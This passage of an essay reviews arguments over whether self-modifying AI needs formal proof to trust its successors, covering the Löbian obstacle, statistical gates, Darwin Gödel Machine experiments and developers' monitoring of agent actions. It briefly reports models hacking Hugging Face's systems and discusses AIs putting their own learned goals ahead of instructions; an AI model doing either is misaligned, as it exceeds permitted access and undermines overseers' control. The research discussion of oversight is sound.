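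The entry admits that the obstacle may well be an artefact of the logical setup, in which case it would not affect agents that reason with probabilities. It then asks anyone who thinks so to show how probabilistic reasoning resolves the problem, which amounts to asking for Christiano's missing possibility proof. That is a fair request to make of a theorist, but an engineer whose system already works might reasonably ignore it.

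The entry also warns that results from unrealistic models may not generalise, and that mistakes are easier to miss when nobody can run the code. A further objection, which Soares openly acknowledges, is that the method selects problems because they are tractable. MIRI kept only problems on which people could do productive mathematics straight away, which ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and which nobody could safely leave to a machine. The Löbian obstacle clearly meets the first condition, since logicians had studied provability for decades, but a problem doesn't matter more for AI because mathematicians can easily work on it. Only the last condition concerns importance, and critics dispute whether the obstacle meets it. In his 2016 comments Soares called the choice of which unresolved questions to pursue "very much a question of mathematical intuition", and said that such intuitions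 are very hard to pass on.

Some readers of *MIRI's Approach* thought that assuming unlimited computing power could mislead. One used the diamond example to argue that a limited agent poses a different problem. An agent with unlimited computing power can derive everything from a single exact model of the world, so its designer has to ask what happens to the goal if carbon atoms turn out not to be basic parts of that model. A limited agent would switch between several models, some coarser than others, and its designer would have to make sure that "carbon atom" kept its meaning from one model to the next. Ordinary machine-learning research might solve that problem.

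Another reader compared AI to computer graphics, where programmers combine many special-case approximations and test them by experiment because the whole is too complex to analyse formally. Soares replied that people could have said the same of the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of logical sentences using many ad hoc rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts depend on one another, and Soares said these models replaced a whole class of ad hoc solutions. The reader answered that the models had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. Even on the reader's account, there was a theory to be found, though it changed less of the practice than Soares suggested.

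### What a better theory would be for

Even a correct theory of self-trust would need some route by which it made AI safer. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that people had defended this kind of research in several ways and often left unclear which they meant. "Highly reliable agent designs" is the name for MIRI's programme of working out how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Rice and Manheim distinguish four cases for it:

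- *Incidental utility*: the research teaches people something useful about AI safety. This makes no claim that it is more valuable than other safety research.
- *Deconfusion*: people need to become less confused about minds and agency before they can hope to make advanced AI safe. They may not need a precise theory for that.
- *Precise specification*: the research will produce a theory exact enough for people to build at least one advanced AI from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
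- *Prediction*: the research will produce a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, even one that its makers trained by machine learning and do not understand.

The last two, precise specification and prediction, are more ambitious forms of deconfusion. A theory that explains one purpose-built agent would be enough for precise specification, but prediction requires a theory that also covers any agent other developers build.

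Soares's symptom argument is mainly a case for deconfusion. He wrote that building practical AI systems out of theorem provers that reason about themselves is "in no way the goal". In an email appended to Soares's comments, Yudkowsky similarly expected the benefit to come mainly from stating open problems clearly, and then from the simple ideas at the core of a solution, because the complicated parts would not carry over to real AIs. More recently, *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes using proofs to understand how systems behave, without aiming at provably safe AGI. But Soares also hoped that theory would make it easier to design systems whose reasoning people understand in a principled way, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI comes first. That is closer to precise specification, and it depends on developers using the theory.

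Rice and Manheim report different objections to these cases. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that an imprecise theory cannot help across several steps, from a theory of agency to machine learning and then to AGI. This is an objection to deconfusion on its own. A precise theory might survive those steps, but Shah doubts that MIRI's work will produce one. Christiano has also become less hopeful. In 2013 he thought the record justified optimism about finding a natural formal framework for human reasoning, but a 2017 summary of his views that Rice and Manheim cite includes reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be "messy". A precisely specified design would also have to be ready before other people build AGI, or it would come too late to be used.

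Prediction would avoid that problem if it worked, because it applies to systems built by other methods. But prediction may not need a theory of ideal reasoning. The research group ARC wants to estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. One of ARC's best results so far is an algorithm that works from a simple neural network's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

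## The case that the obstacle will not matter in practice

The sceptics accept that, because of Löb's theorem, an agent that acts only on proofs cannot approve its successor on general grounds. Some of them think that capable AI systems will reason in other ways and never meet the problem. Others think the problem might arise, but that safety researchers have better things to work on. Several hold both views, so readers can easily lose track of which one a given argument supports.

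### People and program analysers

In the 2013 discussion in which Christiano defended MIRI's research, Steinhardt gave two examples of reasoning about behaviour that Löb's theorem does not seem to hinder. One, the example Christiano answered, was ordinary human foresight. Human reasoning seemed to Steinhardt so far from running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems that he thought them an abstruse place to start.

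His other example was program analysis, the use of programs to check other programs. Rice's theorem, a generalisation of the halting result, implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given interesting property. Analysts still get useful results. A typical analyser takes a program and a specification, such as "never uses memory before allocating it", and returns a proof, a counterexample or "unsure". It looks for conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, so it never passes a faulty program but returns "unsure" for some correct ones. An AI that got "unsure" about a change to its own code could propose a different change.

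Fallenstein replied that undecidability was irrelevant. It rules out a method that works for every program, and she agreed that this implies little about the programs anyone cares about. Löb's theorem blocks a specific inference about a specific successor, from "it acts only on what it proves safe" to "what it does is safe". An analyser that may fail to reach a verdict doesn't help if it fails on the successor that the agent wants to build.

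Steinhardt said he would not use that inference and would require a separate proof of safety for every proposed change. Fallenstein pointed out that MIRI's work starts from the same rule, and that anyone who finds the rule reassuring is already inferring "this change is safe" from "there is a proof that this change is safe". A human designer can make that inference from outside the system. But if the AI is the first in a line of a million, each built by the one before, neither it nor its designers can examine the last one in detail, so the AI needs the same general argument that its designers need.

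This is a good answer to the example of program analysis. Another participant observed that analysers avoid Löb's theorem because they are not very general and never assert that their own proof system is sound. He had written one to check that compiled code never reads a value of the wrong type. He had worked out the form of the proof, and the program only filled in the details. An AI that designs other AIs would have to find the form of the proof for itself.

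The reply is much weaker against the example of human foresight. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle, and relied instead on her argument that such reasoning gives too little confidence for a long series of self-modifications. When she asked Steinhardt, he said he expected there to be some form of reasoning that was closer to human thought than to logic, escaped Löb's theorem and was still safe enough for an AI that rewrites itself. She thought this was possible but not very likely, and she didn't expect AGI research to find a safe form of reasoning automatically.

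Steinhardt's underlying complaint was that MIRI had no concrete examples of the obstacle, while every case he knew from building and verifying AI systems suggested that it would not matter in practice. Fallenstein could offer toy models, but not a realistic self-rewriting AGI that runs into the obstacle, because she could not write down any realistic AGI. That is a fair excuse, but it gives a sceptic no additional reason to worry.

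Another participant in the discussion did offer an example, in which an AI with a robot arm bakes cakes in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI's makers then let it edit its own code, subject to the same veto. The module could let the AI replace a slow sorting routine with a faster one, because it could prove that both always give the same output, so the edit is no riskier than leaving the code alone. But the participant also asked whether the module could approve the changes needed for a large improvement. A new planner that finds recipes the old one would have missed is not equivalent to any existing code, so the module may need general grounds for trusting it.

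### What the reviewers expected of real systems

Three years later, while deciding on a grant, Open Philanthropy commissioned expert assessments of MIRI's papers and published them in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). One of the papers, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, built a reflection principle into HOL, a logic used in proof-checking software. Two of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers reviewed it. Both thought it made progress on the problem it addressed, and one called it the most impressive MIRI work they knew, but both doubted that practical AI systems would face this problem.

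The adviser who was impressed by the paper was the more dismissive of its relevance. This adviser expected agents to be heuristic reasoners, and added that people might build "tool AIs" that are not agents at all. The adviser thought the work would matter if AI developed very differently, into systems that reason by rules or by proving theorems. But that would probably take much longer, making the problem less urgent, and the adviser expected there to be easier ways around it. The overall rating was "less promising than usual". Soares replied that the difference between a tool and an agent hardly affects whether the research is useful, but he put off explaining why.

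The other adviser made two forecasts, and Soares agreed with both. The first was that a probabilistic reasoner would probably not have the problem if it judged its own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use to judge theirs. For example, a weather forecaster who has been right on nine days out of ten can reasonably rely on tomorrow's forecast without proving anything about forecasting. The second was that people were unlikely to understand practical AI systems well enough to prove strong claims about them. If both forecasts came true, the research would probably be irrelevant. It would also be irrelevant if developers trained systems to reason well and learned from experience how reliable they were, which is roughly what has happened since. Readers cannot check the most important step, the adviser's analysis behind the first forecast, because the review does not include it.

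This adviser did not regard the question as closed. Anyone who thought it was, the review said, "has probably not seriously engaged with the argument in favor". Mathematical proof has been a powerful tool, nobody fully understands how to apply it to systems that reason about themselves, and nobody knows what reliable reasoners will look like in future. The adviser described two ways in which the work could turn out to be relevant:

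- People might manage to prove strong properties of AI systems, for instance that a system will never do anything "obviously dumb", while still leaving it a wide choice of actions.
- Practical systems might reason in a way that resembles logic closely enough for the same difficulties to appear, even though they prove nothing.

The adviser rated the work "fairly typical" of AI safety research. In the adviser's view, its assumptions about how AI will develop were somewhat less plausible than those behind other projects, but the case for its relevance was significantly stronger if those assumptions held.

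An internal review of a different paper, on logical uncertainty, gave an example of research the reviewer would prefer. Q-learning, a common method for training AI systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers noticed this, devised a variant called double Q-learning to correct it, and found that the variant improved the performance of modern systems. A similar bias in a reasoning system might show up as overconfidence, so finding and fixing it in a working system would help directly. Soares agreed that this was good research but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

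### Christiano on judging a successor

The more sympathetic adviser cited Christiano's Arbital essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, in which Christiano is more sceptical than he was in his 2013 comments. He still thinks there are open questions about how a reasoner should regard its own conclusions, but he doubts that keeping an AI's goals stable while it improves itself is an especially important safety problem.

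He imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity, whether empirical or mathematical, as well as people do. Let U measure how good an outcome is by those values. If A is thinking of building another agent, B, it needs to estimate

E[U | A builds B],

the expected value of U given that B exists. To Christiano this is a quantity like any other. Since A estimates as well as people do, it will not predictably set the figure too high or too low. If B also tries to maximise U, A should recognise that B's existence will tend to be good. At the dam, A would estimate the chance of a flood if it handed over the gates and compare it with the chance if it kept them. It could use B's design and the results of trial runs, and it would not have to prove that B's reasoning is sound.

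Christiano concludes that developers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, and that if they don't, they can safely leave it to such an AI. This conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that A matches people at every kind of estimate, including judging what its successors will do. His argument includes no account of how A would do this, and an actual AI might write excellent code and still judge its successors poorly. He also assumes that A shares our values, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Christiano could accept all this, because he claims only that Löb's theorem adds no separate difficulty to building A.

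One objection is that self-modification requires extremely high confidence. Christiano answers that a well-calibrated agent with our values would already take the right amount of care. It might take so much care that less scrupulous competitors overtook it, so knowing how to build reliable successors would be valuable. But a human-level AI could do that research itself, and the remaining question is how much people gain by doing it early. He thinks they gain little, for reasons that he presents mostly as intuitions:

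- *Few changes matter.* Ten successive improvements of 30 per cent multiply efficiency by 1.3 ten times over, or more than thirteenfold. By then the AI is so much better at designing AI that the earlier work is obsolete. Christiano would therefore speak of "tens" of changes and not billions.
- *Small changes can wait.* Developers can collect small edits until together they are worth 30 per cent, then check them as one package. While they wait, the old system still works at 1/1.3, or about 77 per cent, of the speed it could have had, so the delay costs less than a quarter.
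- *The dangerous kind of bug is unusual.* It has to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while changing what the program aims at, and then stay hidden. Most bugs are not like that, and earlier versions of the system can watch a new one at work.
- *Nobody is attacking the design.* Rare faults are most dangerous in computer security because an adversary searches for them. Christiano sees no real equivalent when an AI designs its successor.

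Fallenstein saw the timing differently. In her interview with MIRI, she admitted that starting so early was risky and that the research might be a dead end, but she feared that waiting until people understood how AGI would work would leave too little time before an intelligence explosion. Christiano's plan to have AI do this research depends on a period when AI is capable enough to do it and people can still act on the results.

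Another objection is that if an AI's designers leave out some valid pattern of argument, the AI may regard that pattern as a mistake and build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects any effective reasoner to adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. People have done much the same, arguing about rules of logic and revising them to fit the facts, even though natural selection, which produced their brains, does not reason logically. He says that people have no axiom of self-trust either, and that they trust themselves, as far as they do, because they have seen how often they are right.

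On this view, an agent should treat its own judgement like a wise colleague's, as evidence that can be outweighed by other evidence. Christiano applies this to the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". An agent that learns it has given the sentence 49% has learned that the sentence is true, so it comes to believe it. This works if the sentence refers to the probability the agent held before it looked. If it refers to whatever probability the agent holds now, believing it makes it false, and the problem returns. The example shows how an agent can revise a particular judgement about itself, but not that every such sentence is harmless.

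Nobody understands how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or how the output of a reasoning process can count as evidence, and Christiano leaves both questions open. He thinks they need different techniques from the ones MIRI was using. He has little hope for rules that permit an agent to create successors unless the rules also improve the agent's predictions.

### Dewey's estimate and Soares's reply

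*My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) assesses the whole programme of which the Löbian obstacle is one part. Daniel Dewey led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety when he wrote it. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning are unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about any advanced AI if they have no reason to be confident that it shares their aims. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would give them that confidence.

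Dewey described the goal of MIRI's research as a complete set of axioms for some aspect of reasoning, and he could find no case where anyone had used such a description to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. The nearest candidate was AIXI. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he thought that fell well short of what MIRI hoped for. Researchers would also have to approximate any such theory to use it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Even a correct description might not help. For example, one can perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation to an ideal predictor without learning how the network works or when it will fail. Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at about 25%.

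The programme also had fewer strong supporters among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising. He considered this imperfect evidence because he thought MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy, although few philosophers had taken it up. But MIRI's other topics, such as how to give an AI the right values, had attracted AI researchers, so he did not think MIRI's unusual style explained the lack of interest. Given both doubts, he estimated a chance of about 20% that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI, assuming they did little other alignment research.

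Dewey then dropped that assumption and lowered the figure to about 10%, because he thought a better approach was to train AI to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback. Such a system would not need to imitate people perfectly. It could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with a human before acting. If it did lack some deeper understanding, earlier, weaker systems would probably fail in ways that revealed the gap. Dewey allowed that some failures might appear only in very capable systems, and that parts of MIRI's theory might prove necessary after all. His figures cover the whole programme, so they are weak evidence about the Löbian obstacle in particular. He still wanted the work to continue, because few others would fund it and he thought MIRI was about the right size to find out whether it mattered more than it seemed to.

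In a reply beneath the post, Soares wrote that he did not expect AGI code to be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe", which is a much weaker demand than Fallenstein made in 2013. He worried about small early decisions that make a system very hard to align later. A comparable decision was made in the early 1970s, when the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs have had security holes because of it ever since. Soares thought AIXI had achieved little because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He considered Bayes, Shannon and Turing better precedents because people could learn from their theories which tools to use.

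Another commenter guessed that a mature version of MIRI's theory would describe only part of an AI system, and could still be useful. Engineers who write software in which several processes share data use temporal logic, a language for stating requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". Temporal logic doesn't cover how fast the program runs or how it looks on the screen, but it makes the shared parts much easier to get right. A theory of self-trust might help in the same limited way, and Dewey's doubts about complete sets of axioms would then be a weaker objection to it. But temporal logic became useful because it solved a problem that programmers already had.

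Another commenter pointed out that Dewey's preferred alternative had received much less criticism than MIRI's programme. Still, Dewey has so far been right about the kind of AI that people would build. Developers still make the leading systems by training neural networks, partly on human examples and feedback. This doesn't show that such training will keep much more capable systems safe, and his low figure for MIRI's work depended partly on expecting that it would.

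The sceptics' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their opinions, though well informed, come from a small group of people who had discussed the question with one another. When Dewey weighed the programme's lack of support among AI researchers, his biggest single piece of evidence was probably the judgement of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, and he based his view of the alternative largely on Christiano's writing. According to a commenter on his post, Christiano and Steinhardt were two of the four advisers consulted on the MIRI grant.

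### Existence and priority

In three of their arguments, the sceptics deny that the obstacle will exist for the AI systems people actually build. Steinhardt appeals to human foresight, the advisers expect heuristic or probabilistic reasoners to escape the obstacle, and Christiano claims that an agent can estimate a successor's value like any other quantity. All three arguments would be weaker if reasoning with probabilities turned out to have a similar limit.

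The other arguments are only against giving the obstacle priority. Program analysis lets an AI make many useful changes without the blocked inference, although some changes may still need it. Christiano's case for leaving the problem to a human-level AI would still hold if someone found a probabilistic version of the obstacle, as long as that AI could be trusted to work on it. Dewey's case for training AI on human reasoning would also hold, unless the probabilistic version affected systems trained that way. These arguments depend on which kinds of AI people build and how much time they have to correct mistakes.

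## Does a long chain of self-modifications require proof?

Fallenstein spoke of billions of rewrites and Christiano of tens. Much of their disagreement follows from that difference, because the more rewrites there are, the less risk is acceptable in each one.

### How small each risk must be

Suppose an AI will rewrite itself a billion times, and each rewrite independently has the same chance p of corrupting its goals. The chance that every rewrite goes well is then (1 − p) to the billionth power. For this to be 99%, p must be about one in 100 billion, the figure Fallenstein gave in her interview with MIRI. At one in a billion, the goals would survive only about 37% of the time, and at one in a million they would practically never survive. An AI that needed only twenty redesigns could reach 99% with a risk of about one in 2,000 each time.

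The result is very different if the failures are correlated. Suppose the same program checks every rewrite, and it has a 99% chance of being perfect and a 1% chance of being so faulty that every rewrite it approves is bad. Each rewrite then has a 1% risk of being bad, a billion times the risk allowed in the independent case, but the whole chain still has a 99% chance of success.

A risk of one in 100 billion at every step is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Still, a more careful version of the sum supports Fallenstein's view that most steps need extreme confidence. Whether or not the failures are independent, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

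(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …,

where each p is the chance that a rewrite fails *given that all the earlier ones succeeded*. For the product to reach 99%, the p's can add up to only about 0.01. So at most about a million of the billion rewrites can carry a risk above one in 100 million. The chain with the single checker meets this condition too: if the first rewrite goes well, the checker must be perfect, and all the later risks are zero.

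Nearly every step therefore has to be extremely safe, but the AI needs only one reason for thinking so, provided it covers all billion steps. Formal proof works this way, as Yudkowsky argued, and other methods might too.

### Steinhardt's martingale

Steinhardt proposed one such method. He described a martingale as a process that "somehow manages to correlate all of its failures with each other". Such a process can keep the total risk low over very long periods even if every step involves chance.

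The version that matters here is the non-negative supermartingale. This is a sequence of numbers M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, none of them below zero, in which the expected next value, given everything so far, is never higher than the present value. Ville's inequality limits how likely such a sequence is ever to reach a high level c:

the chance that some Mₙ is at least c is no more than M₀ / c.

A gambler's money in fair or unfavourable games behaves like this. Suppose she starts with £1 and plans to stop if she ever has at least £100. No plan can raise her expected money above £1, and she has at least £100 whenever she succeeds, so her chance of success is at most 1%. This limit holds however many rounds she plays and however much she can win or lose in each.

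To apply this to an AI, let M measure how far its goals have drifted, starting at 1, and suppose the goals are lost if M reaches 100. If no rewrite raises the expected value of M, the chance of ever losing the goals is at most 1%, even over a billion rewrites.

The condition on each step is hard to justify. If M sometimes rises, it must also sometimes fall, or its expected value would go up. So something must correct the drift. Fallenstein assumed that nothing would, because later versions would protect an altered goal. If drift can only grow, the condition holds only when each rewrite adds no drift with probability 1, which makes the martingale condition as strict as requiring perfection.

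One could instead define M as the true probability, given everything that has happened so far, that the goals will eventually be lost. This M meets the condition automatically, because today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. But then M₀ is the total risk, which is the number we wanted to find.

### A statistical gate

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, avoid this problem by applying a supermartingale to the evidence for a change rather than to the AI's goals. Their system compares a new version with the current one on fresh test examples. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises when the new version does better and falls when it does worse. The system adopts the new version only if the score reaches 1/α. If the new version is no better on average, the score is a non-negative supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the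 chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

Each test uses up part of a fixed error budget δ. The k-th test may, for example, use δ/[k(k + 1)], and these amounts never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. The chance of *ever* adopting a change that brings no improvement is then at most δ. The tests need not be independent, but each must be valid given what came before. The system can ensure this by fixing the candidate before drawing the examples.

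Without such a budget, small errors soon add up. In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. When it accepted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change within 40 rounds in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs.

The budget also requires less data than one might expect. With δ at 1%, the billionth test is allowed an error probability of only about one in 10²⁰. At that level, by a formula that Wu and colleagues give for a simple fixed-size test, about 1.4 million examples would give a 90% chance of confirming an improvement of one percentage point. At the usual 5% level, the same test needs about 210,000. So proof is not the only way to reach error probabilities far below one in 100 billion.

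However, this extreme confidence applies only to the average score on examples the tester can draw today. A new version could score better on average and still do something disastrous in a rare situation, or in one that will arise only when it is far more capable. Fallenstein objected to large experiments because nobody can sample those situations, and an error budget doesn't solve that problem. The guarantee also depends on a protected layer that the system may not rewrite, which consists of the evaluator, the test data and the record of the budget. Wu and colleagues state that a change to this layer needs a separate argument.

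A gate must also accept good changes, because a system whose gate rejects everything is safe but can never improve. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for an endless series of changes. The gate's chances of accepting a bad change must add up to a finite total, and its chance of accepting a good one must not shrink towards zero.

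### Verifying one change or a whole line of builders

In the 2013 discussion, Steinhardt also sketched how an AI could check changes to itself with existing tools. He imagined a program that repeatedly chooses an action, updates its picture of the world and calculates how well things are going. To replace the procedure that chooses actions, the AI must show that from some point on the new procedure will always do better than the old one would have. The AI decides which replacement to propose, so it can pick one that is easy to check.

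At the dam, for instance, the AI could divide the river levels into ten bands. For each band and each setting of the gates, it would list every band the river might reach next, including some unlikely ones. If no path through this list leads to a flood, the new procedure is safe. The check always finishes because the number of combinations is finite.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a gate this cautious must miss some real improvements if it always reaches a decision, never accepts a change that is not an improvement, and has no limit on the programs it may have to judge. The proof is a diagonal argument, in which the proposed program's behaviour depends on the gate's own verdict about it. Letting the gate decide partly at random, with a bounded chance of error, does not avoid this. If there is a known, finite number of proposals and the gate evaluates each only up to a fixed limit,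 it can check them all and need not miss any improvements. Steinhardt was content to miss some improvements, so the theorem is no objection to his scheme.

Fallenstein's objection was about procedures that go on to write other procedures. Her argument from the line of a million AIs amounts to an induction:

1. The first AI is safe.
2. A safe AI builds a successor only after proving that the successor is safe.
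3. Whatever these AIs prove is true.
4. So every AI in the line is safe.

When the first AI considers building the second, it must also consider the third and fourth, because the second will build them. A table of river levels can't cover this, since it would need an entry for every program that any later AI might write. The first AI needs the whole induction, and the Löbian obstacle blocks step 3.

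The designers could put the checker outside the line of AIs and forbid every AI to alter it, an option that neither of them discussed at length. The designers would then need to trust the checker only once, and no AI in the line would have to trust another's proofs. Wu and colleagues protect their verifier this way. The approach works for properties that the checker can test one change at a time, as long as nobody has reason to replace the checker. Fallenstein's argument still applies to an AI that must eventually improve its own standards of proof, or that builds successors that the checker cannot test.

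### An emulated brain and a simulated successor

To find where she disagreed with Steinhardt, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of his brain that wanted to become superintelligent while keeping its values. It would consider billions of mostly small changes to itself, using careful human reasoning to decide which were safe. She expected that it would either realise how much confidence it needed at each step and give up long before the billionth, or carry on until it had very different values or stopped working altogether. As with John Doe, formal proof was the only way she knew for it to succeed.

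The example is well chosen, because the emulation can do everything human reasoning can, without the usual limit on how much people can change themselves. But it relies on intuition about a case nobody has observed. The emulation could instead make a few dozen large changes, or keep an unmodified copy of itself to examine each new version. Steinhardt did not think the example captured their disagreement very well.

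Another participant objected that Yudkowsky had assumed, without showing, that a self-modifying AI must overcome the Löbian obstacle. He pointed to GOLEM, an architecture by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which a system runs a proposed successor in simulation and doesn't need to prove anything about it. Program analysis could help find situations where the old and new versions behave differently, and where that analysis failed, the system could sample situations at random. This approach avoids the obstacle, but it is open to Fallenstein's objection to experiments.

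### Self-improvement by testing

Researchers have since built systems that improve themselves by experiment. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proofs in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even giving a coding agent more tools may not help, because the effect depends on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. A testing tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

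Their system consists of a language model with fixed weights and Python code that determines how the agent uses the model. The first agent could do little more than run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines the records of its own tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent first attempts ten coding tasks, and stronger agents go on to larger sets of up to 200. Any agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

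After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system's changes to itself included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best. The search used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but some of the gains carried over to another model. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

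This is good evidence against the broad claim that self-improvement needs proof, but the conditions are almost the opposite of Fallenstein's. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and the search benefited from keeping such versions. A mistake does little damage here because the older agents remain in the archive and the agents cannot edit the archive, the selection rule or the tests. A better score also doesn't show that an agent has kept its goals. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks miss properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify misalignment. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and found no harmful behaviour.

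Later systems have extended the idea. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of whole family lines of agents, not only single agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), other recent systems, such as Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can even modify their procedure for making modifications. That procedure was one of the fixed parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine relied on.

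### The evidence developers use

The large AI companies also use their models to build the next ones. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures that Anthropic published in September 2026. By the company's measure, its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Anthropic had found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

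About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and another program checked every action before an agent could carry it out. In August, that program made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated checks. About 50 of the most serious cases went to a person each week. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

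Developers rely on tests, monitoring and the ability to stop, none of which is proof in Fallenstein's sense. Ghaffary also reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People noticed the failure and intervened only after it had happened.

Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. They can include proofs, but also much weaker evidence. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was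 a survey about how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

A survey of this kind gives far less confidence than a billion unsupervised rewrites would need. The developers are making a smaller claim, about one system at a time, with people present.

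### Modifications that carry proofs

Amin's design for self-modification with proofs has three parts: the system that changes, a proposer that suggests each change with evidence for it, and a small trusted gate that checks the evidence. The proposer can be an untrusted language model, because the gate rejects wrong proofs. This partly answers Muehlhauser's complaint about the labour of verification, since the model can write the proofs.

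Her main example is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules. Under the original rules, using a number as an operation has no meaning. A proposed change gives it one, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 multiplies all three and returns 24. The proposal comes with a proof that every program that worked before still gives the same result. The proof checker Lean verifies this proof, so the gate accepts the change. The gate rejects another proposal, which would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists for it.

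The guarantee holds however many changes the system makes, as a long chain requires, but it is fairly narrow. Nobody has a definition of "keeps the same goals" as exact as the one for "old programs still give the same results". A rule that preserves all existing behaviour would also exclude many potentially useful improvements, such as a planner that makes better choices than the old one in the same situations.

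Amin lets the system change the gate's rules, but only through another gate one level up. This resembles the towers of proof systems that logicians have used to get around Löb's theorem. The proof checker stays outside the system's control, so the example does not address whether a system could approve a replacement for its own checker. Amin's open questions include the theory of repeated reflection and which systems and gates can never work together.

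### Declining to build a successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI with no good grounds for approving a successor may not build one. He reasons that a more capable successor threatens its maker in the same way that a highly capable AI threatens people, because it may have different goals and will be better at achieving them.

Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve this. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and learns to value casting. It makes more paper clips but fails by the first AI's standards. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own learned goals among billions of parameters and transfer them. People face the same problem and have not solved it.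 An exact copy has the same goals, but if the goal is "maximise the metal that *I* bend", the copy competes with the original.

Salib thinks that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. He expects recognising the risk to be the easiest and alignment the hardest. If so, an AI would see the danger before it could avoid it, and would wait. He predicts that progress would then stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the decision were left to the AIs.

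Salib's AI has real reasons to doubt its successor, unlike a proof-based agent facing the Löbian obstacle. If he is right, long unsupervised chains of self-modification will not begin until some AI finds a way to trust its successor, by proof or otherwise.

Human behaviour is some evidence against Salib's argument, because many people recognise the risk and build more capable AI anyway, partly for fear of being overtaken. Salib replies that AIs could probably coordinate better, and cites recent work in game theory. His argument also requires an AI that puts its own learned goals ahead of its instructions. Claude now does a good deal of the work on its own successors, but Anthropic assigns that work, so this is poor evidence about what an AI would choose for itself.

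### When supervision falls behind

Currently, people and fixed programs outside the system correct its mistakes. In Steinhardt's terms, they bring the drift back down, so each change can carry a risk that would be far too large in an unsupervised chain. How long they can keep doing this is uncertain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude produces code faster than people can check it.

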